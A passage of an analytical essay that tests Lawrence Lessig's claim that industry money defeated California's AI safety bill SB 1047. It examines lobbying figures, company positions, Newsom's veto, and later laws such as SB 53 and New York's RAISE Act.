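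Other complaints about vagueness were weaker. The R Street coalition said the $100 million threshold was unworkable because large customers negotiate private prices for cloud computing, so no "average market price" exists. But the bill let developers reasonably estimate the cost themselves, and the uncertainty would have mattered only for models close to the threshold.

### Leaving it to Congress

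OpenAI (2024) objected mainly that the bill dealt with matters for the federal government. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote to Wiener that chemical, biological and nuclear risks were national security matters, that federal agencies had the expertise to handle them, and that states would compete with those agencies for scarce specialists. He preferred national rules to a "patchwork of state laws". Lofgren and Eshoo agreed, although they had defended California's privacy and clean air laws against federal interference. They saw AI as different because the federal government would have to negotiate international rules for it.

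Andreessen Horowitz also objected on constitutional grounds that SB 1047 would burden trade between states and reach companies with no connection to California. Wiener said the bill would apply only to companies doing business in California. The final definition of "developer" contains no such limit, so a court might have had to supply one.

The obvious reply is that Congress had done very little. Wiener told Lofgren that, apart from the law to ban TikTok, Congress hadn't passed major technology legislation since computers used floppy disks. Gandhi pointed out that a state law wouldn't constrain Congress, which could override SB 1047 whenever it passed something better. Kwon said OpenAI supported three federal bills, which he described as backing the government's AI Safety Institute, widening access to research computing, and addressing education. He didn't describe any of them as requiring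 a company to follow a safety protocol.

Lessig doesn't discuss federal authority as such, but he calls SB 1047 a backstop and warns that Donald Trump had promised to remove "even the minimal protections" of the Biden administration, which "would be catastrophic". Lofgren was more optimistic, saying on the day of the veto in House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto* (2024) that Congress and the administration were "both moving on AI governance".

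Lessig was right that Trump would revoke Biden's executive order on AI, which had required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government. Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, but that alone doesn't show whether the revocation was catastrophic.

In May 2025, House Republicans proposed a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws, which the Senate rejected 99–1 in July. In November, Representative Doris Matsui, a California Democrat, objected to a reported draft order that would withhold broadband funds from states with "onerous" AI laws, calling it an attempt to "weaponize" federal funding (Matsui 2025). Trump signed an order against state AI laws in December.

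In June 2026 Congress was considering the Great American AI Act, which would override certain state AI laws for three years. More than 130 groups opposed it, warning in Demand Progress' *130+ Groups Ask Congress to Reject AI Preemption Bill* that it would effectively end state safeguards. Had Newsom signed SB 1047, the law would have been an obvious target for such efforts, so even Lessig's backstop would have depended on Congress leaving it alone.

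## What lobbying, alliances and later laws show about motive

### The money

Lessig blamed the power of money without giving any figures. The biggest figure on record comes from Google, which reported spending more than $10.7 million on lobbying in California in the third quarter of 2024, the largest quarterly total in a decade, according to CalMatters (2024). Some of that went towards fighting SB 1047, but the total is easy to misread because Google gave $9.75 million of it to two trade groups. They spent about the same amount on a media campaign against two bills, including AB 886, that would have made tech companies help pay for journalism.

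That leaves roughly $1 million for everything else Google lobbied on that summer. The trade groups may also have used some of Google's money against SB 1047, but California doesn't make companies report their spending bill by bill. It also doesn't make them disclose which offices their lobbyists visited (CalMatters, 2025), so the filings can't show how hard anyone lobbied Newsom.

Google spent more on state lobbying in 2024 than in the previous 20 years combined. Most of what it spent that summer went to lobbying on bills that would have charged it directly. That spending reflects ordinary self-interest, but it doesn't explain why Google opposed SB 1047.

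The donations to members of Congress are also hard to interpret. Lovely (2024) reported in *California's AI Safety Bill Is a Mask-Off Moment for the Industry* that Zoe Lofgren had taken hundreds of thousands of dollars from Big Tech and venture capital, and that her daughter worked on Google's legal team. Transformer's *Gavin Newsom has caved to the billionaires*, an opinion piece, names Google as a major donor to Lofgren, Anna Eshoo and Ro Khanna, all of whom signed the letter asking Newsom to veto the bill. The donations would be stronger evidence if any of the three had changed position after receiving them. Politicians from Silicon Valley have reasons to worry about its economy whoever funds them, and donors tend to pick politicians who already agree with them.

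The bill's sponsors faced questions about money too. Dan Hendrycks, who founded the Center for AI Safety, gave away about $20 million of equity in an AI company after critics called it a conflict of interest. This account comes from Scott Alexander's *SB 1047: Our Side of the Story* (2024), a blog post by a supporter who relied on anonymous sources in the campaign. Giving up the equity is good evidence that Hendrycks was sincere, but not that the bill was good.

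### Who stood where

If companies opposed SB 1047 because it would bind them, Anthropic should have opposed it too. At first it withheld its support. In a July letter to the Assembly, Anthropic (2024) asked legislators to drop most enforcement that would come before any harm, and instead to make companies share liability after a catastrophe if flaws in their safety protocols had contributed to it. Anthropic also wanted narrower whistleblower protections that excluded contractors, and 15 days to report a safety incident instead of 72 hours.

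Anthropic got only part of what it asked for. The AI safety researcher Michael Cohen, whose analysis Obsolete reported, listed weaker whistleblower protections and optional auditors among the main things it didn't get. Even so, Anthropic judged in August that the bill "likely presents a feasible compliance burden".

Anthropic, the large developer friendliest to the bill, tried to weaken both of the provisions Lessig named, which is the strongest written evidence that such companies disliked them. But it later came to favor the bill with both provisions still in it, which weakens his argument. Google and OpenAI had voluntary safety protocols much like Anthropic's and would have faced similar new burdens, yet they opposed the bill. Lessig could say they were less confident of keeping their promises, but it's also possible that Anthropic's leaders took the risks more seriously.

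Anthropic also had selfish reasons to support the bill, since a company that already pays for safety testing gains when the law makes its rivals pay too. When it supported the successor bill in 2025, Anthropic told legislators that without the bill, AI companies could face growing incentives to "dial back" their safety programmes in order to compete.

Elon Musk also backed SB 1047, even though he had called Wiener an "utter scumbag", according to Politico's *Gavin Newsom and Silicon Valley quash AI safety effort* (2024). Musk was in a bitter dispute with OpenAI and may have liked the idea of regulating it. But he was also backing regulation of his own company, since the bill would have covered any xAI model above the threshold.

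Many opponents had no model that the bill would cover. Mozilla and EleutherAI had made no frontier safety promises to escape. Some academic opponents had business interests. Andreessen Horowitz had backed Fei-Fei Li's start-up, as Lovely noted, and the Berkeley professor Ion Stoica co-founded Databricks, an AI company built on open-source software. Those interests gave them reasons to want cheap, open models, which is a different motive from the one Lessig described. The opposition from people and groups without covered models makes it more believable that people at Meta sincerely held the same objections, though Meta also had a business reason to protect Llama, the open-weight model it gives away.

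### Was the bill a gift to the biggest companies?

Some opponents made nearly the reverse accusation, that SB 1047 would lead to regulatory capture. Lofgren and Eshoo warned the Assembly's speaker that the bill could cement the dominance of large AI companies. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, predicted, "Meta will be fine, but AI start-ups will just die."

Google, Meta and OpenAI fought the bill, which counts against the accusation that the largest companies wanted to use it against smaller ones. Alexander thinks their opposition proved that accusation "exactly wrong". The bill was also poorly suited to regulatory capture. It applied only above $100 million in training costs, and Institute for Law & AI (2025) pointed out that very few start-ups have budgets like that. Lovely argued in Obsolete that a licensing system might protect established companies, but that no company wants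 more liability.

Lofgren and Eshoo also warned that if only a few big companies had to comply, those companies could influence the regulators to protect their own power. The companies' opposition in 2024 doesn't rule this out, because a company that fails to stop a law can still spend years influencing how regulators apply it. The August amendments reduced this risk by scrapping the planned Frontier Model Division, as Anthropic and others had asked, but left the state with a board and the power to write rules for auditors.

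LeCun's prediction is also a problem for Lessig, because if Meta would have been fine, it had less to fear from the bill than Lessig supposed. Start-ups could still have suffered if Meta had stopped releasing Llama, even if nobody designed the bill to hurt them.

### Audits, whistleblowers and liability

The companies said little in public about whistleblowers. The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* reported that Meta, Microsoft and Google hardly touched on the subject in lengthy letters to lawmakers, and that Google declined to comment when asked. OpenAI didn't mention whistleblowers, audits or liability in its opposition letter. (A later summary in Future of Life Institute's *Policy Engagement on AI Safety Regulations* (2025) has OpenAI objecting to third-party evaluations and incident reporting, but neither objection is in the letter.)

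This silence is weak evidence, because few companies would want to attack whistleblowers in public, least of all OpenAI, which had just been through a scandal over its exit agreements. Lofgren and Eshoo's statement that they would support the whistleblower provisions is stronger evidence. If they were just passing on the industry's message, and the industry feared whistleblowers most, you'd expect them to attack those provisions or at least keep quiet about them.

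Anthropic gave the most detailed objection to the audits. The state could issue binding requirements for auditors, who would have to measure compliance with the whole bill, including the vague duty of reasonable care. Anthropic thought auditors might neglect the "core safety aspects" if the state handled this badly. That worry is sensible, even though a company could also raise it as an excuse.

Liability came up far more often. Meta, like Lofgren, argued that it would discourage developers from releasing open models. Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice, one of the bill's sponsors, said, "liability is alien to tech. That's what they're worried about."

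If Gandhi was right, Lessig correctly saw that the companies feared enforcement but was wrong about which provisions they feared. An audit checks whether a company did what it said it would do, but a lawsuit over a stranger's attack goes further, because no AI company had promised that nobody would misuse its models. Fear of such lawsuits is self-interested, but it doesn't show that the companies wanted to break their promises.

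### The veto

In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), Newsom said the bill could give the public "a false sense of security" because it covered only the largest and most expensive models, while smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. He also complained that it wasn't based on an empirical analysis of where AI was heading. He rejected OpenAI's main argument, saying a California-only approach "may well be warranted" if Congress failed to act.

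Alexander exaggerates when he says that nobody holds the view that the bill should have covered small models, since the California Chamber of Commerce and its allies later described something close to it as their position on SB 1047. But Newsom's objection that the bill left out small models looks weak, because SB 53, the successor he signed a year later, leaves them out too. Like SB 1047, it applies only above 10^26 computing operations, and it puts its main duties on companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. SB 53 does drop SB 1047's liability rules and audits, and Newsom may have cared more about those than he admitted.

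Opponents of the bill lobbied heavily behind the scenes. According to Transformer, Andreessen Horowitz hired Jason Kinney, a confidant of Newsom's, as a lobbyist, and the investor Ron Conway, who owned stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral, reportedly worked hard to kill the bill. Alexander says Conway had given $200,000 to help Newsom survive a recall vote in 2021. After the veto, Conway and the Democratic megadonor Reid Hoffman praised the governor, according to Politico, and Marc Andreessen thanked him for siding with "California Dynamism", according to Roll Call.

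Catie Stewart, a consultant who used to work for Wiener, told Politico that angering tech donors is "a scary thing" for a politician with presidential ambitions. Newsom's spokesman replied that the governor "rejects the friend-or-enemy framing about the tech industry" and had signed many other AI bills that month.

In a poll with neutral wording agreed on by supporters and opponents, Californians backed the bill by 62 percent to 25, according to Alexander. A governor who sides with donors against the legislature and most voters is what Lessig's theory of institutional corruption would predict.

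But Newsom didn't need much persuading. In May he had told an AI symposium that California could end up in "a perilous position" if it over-regulated. Lorena Gonzalez, who leads the state's labour federation and is no ally of Silicon Valley, told the Los Angeles Times (*Careful not to stifle innovation, Newsom hesitates on major tech bills*, 2024) that he believes even smart regulations get in the way of going fast. Newsom also had a budget to balance, and the investor Kim-Mai Cutler pointed out to Politico that tech drives the biggest swings in the state's income tax revenue. Protecting that revenue would help the industry, but his reason for doing so may have been to pay for schools.

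### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

If Lessig is right, companies will accept weak safety duties and fight enforceable ones. SB 53 is a good test because legislators weakened it in stages. It requires large developers to publish a safety protocol, follow it, and report serious incidents, but it doesn't specify what the protocol must achieve.

An earlier version also required yearly outside audits from 2030. According to a September 2025 analysis by the California Assembly privacy committee, legislators removed the audits "to address opposition concerns". They also cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million and took contractors out of the whistleblower protections. So the opposition got rid of one of the mechanisms Lessig had named and weakened the other.

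The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association, Google's ally in the journalism fight, still opposed the bill unless legislators amended it further. The three trade groups called a $1 million fine excessive for "a possible paperwork error" and asked for at least 60 days to fix violations. They also objected to special whistleblower rules for a single industry. These objections were far more direct than what the big companies had written in 2024. But trade groups don't speak for every member, and Anthropic belonged to TechNet while it was fighting SB 1047.

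The companies' own positions varied more, as this table shows. It draws mainly on the Future of Life Institute's comparison from November 2025.

| | SB 1047 | SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | Federal override of state AI laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Cautious support once amended | Endorsed | None listed | Opposed |
| OpenAI | Opposed | No public stance | None listed | Supported |
| Google | Opposed | TechNet opposed | An industry group with ties to Google opposed | Wanted federal leadership |
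| Meta | Opposed | No public stance | Opposed through affiliated groups | Supported |
| xAI | Musk supported | No public stance | No public stance | No public stance |

After Newsom signed SB 53, Meta called it "a positive step" and OpenAI said it was "pleased", according to Tech Policy Press' *California Signed a Landmark AI Safety Law*. The RAISE Act was tougher. As New York's legislature passed it in 2025, it had fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, protected contractors who blew the whistle, and gave companies 72 hours to report an incident. Meta opposed that one through at least three groups. (Governor Kathy Hochul signed an amended version in December 2025.)

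This pattern fits Lessig's prediction, but a company that sincerely found SB 1047's liability rules too vague would also have preferred SB 53, which doesn't include them.

SB 53 also allows fines against a large developer that breaks its own safety protocol, even if nobody gets hurt, whereas SB 1047's fines depended on harm or an imminent threat. By Lessig's account, the companies should have hated this provision. Perhaps the penalty was too small to be worth a fight, since $1 million is at most 0.2 percent of a year's revenue for any company over the revenue threshold.

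OpenAI tried to soften SB 53 before it passed. In August 2025, its chief global affairs officer asked Newsom to let companies satisfy state rules by following federal or international frameworks (Lehane, 2025, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*). These included voluntary cooperation with a federal agency, so OpenAI could have replaced an enforceable duty with an unenforceable one. The legislature allowed the state to accept federal rules in place of SB 53's, but only if they were at least as strict.

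Andreessen Horowitz also opposed SB 53, according to a newsletter from the advocacy group Project Liberty that summarised Politico's reporting. The firm usually says it defends "little tech", but SB 53's main duties don't apply to small companies. Lovely noted in 2024 that the firm had also invested in OpenAI.

By August 2025, OpenAI, Meta and Google were pressing the White House and Congress to stop states from regulating AI, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Girds for New Battle to Block State AI Rules* (2025). This is consistent with what OpenAI had said about SB 1047, but a company can want to block state laws without wanting a strict federal one.

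SB 813, a California bill on independent auditing, comes closer to what Lessig wanted. He signed a letter supporting it in 2025, and Newsom reportedly signed the bill in September 2026. Its signing weakens the idea that the industry can use its money to keep independent auditing out of California law permanently.

The industry has also begun spending on elections. In August 2025 Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped launch Leading the Future, a network of super PACs with more than $100 million. Its first target was Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman who sponsored the RAISE Act. Lessig would have predicted an attack on the sponsor of an enforceable safety law. However, Anthropic gave $20 million in 2026 to a group that supports AI regulation, so AI money now goes to both sides of the debate over regulation.

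### Promises without a law

Lessig's client Daniel Kokotajlo had trouble giving examples of broken safety rules in June 2024, but by August he had described one to CalMatters, in the article The Markup carried. He said Microsoft released an early OpenAI model to a few thousand users in India in 2022 without the required approval. He thought SB 1047 would have prevented this or led an employee to report it promptly. This is a single allegation about a fairly small release, but the kind of broken promise Lessig had in mind.

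A company can also withdraw a promise openly, as Anthropic did in February 2026 when, according to The Next Web, it dropped its commitments to pause development unilaterally. If even the company that had been friendliest to SB 1047 did this, Lessig had good reason to distrust voluntary commitments. But SB 1047 would also have let developers change their protocols, so it might not have stopped Anthropic.

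By contrast, Reuters reported that OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra that September, a month before its planned release, because the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. A company that wanted safety to be optional could have released it anyway. Still, SB 53 had been in force since January, so OpenAI's safety promises were no longer purely voluntary.
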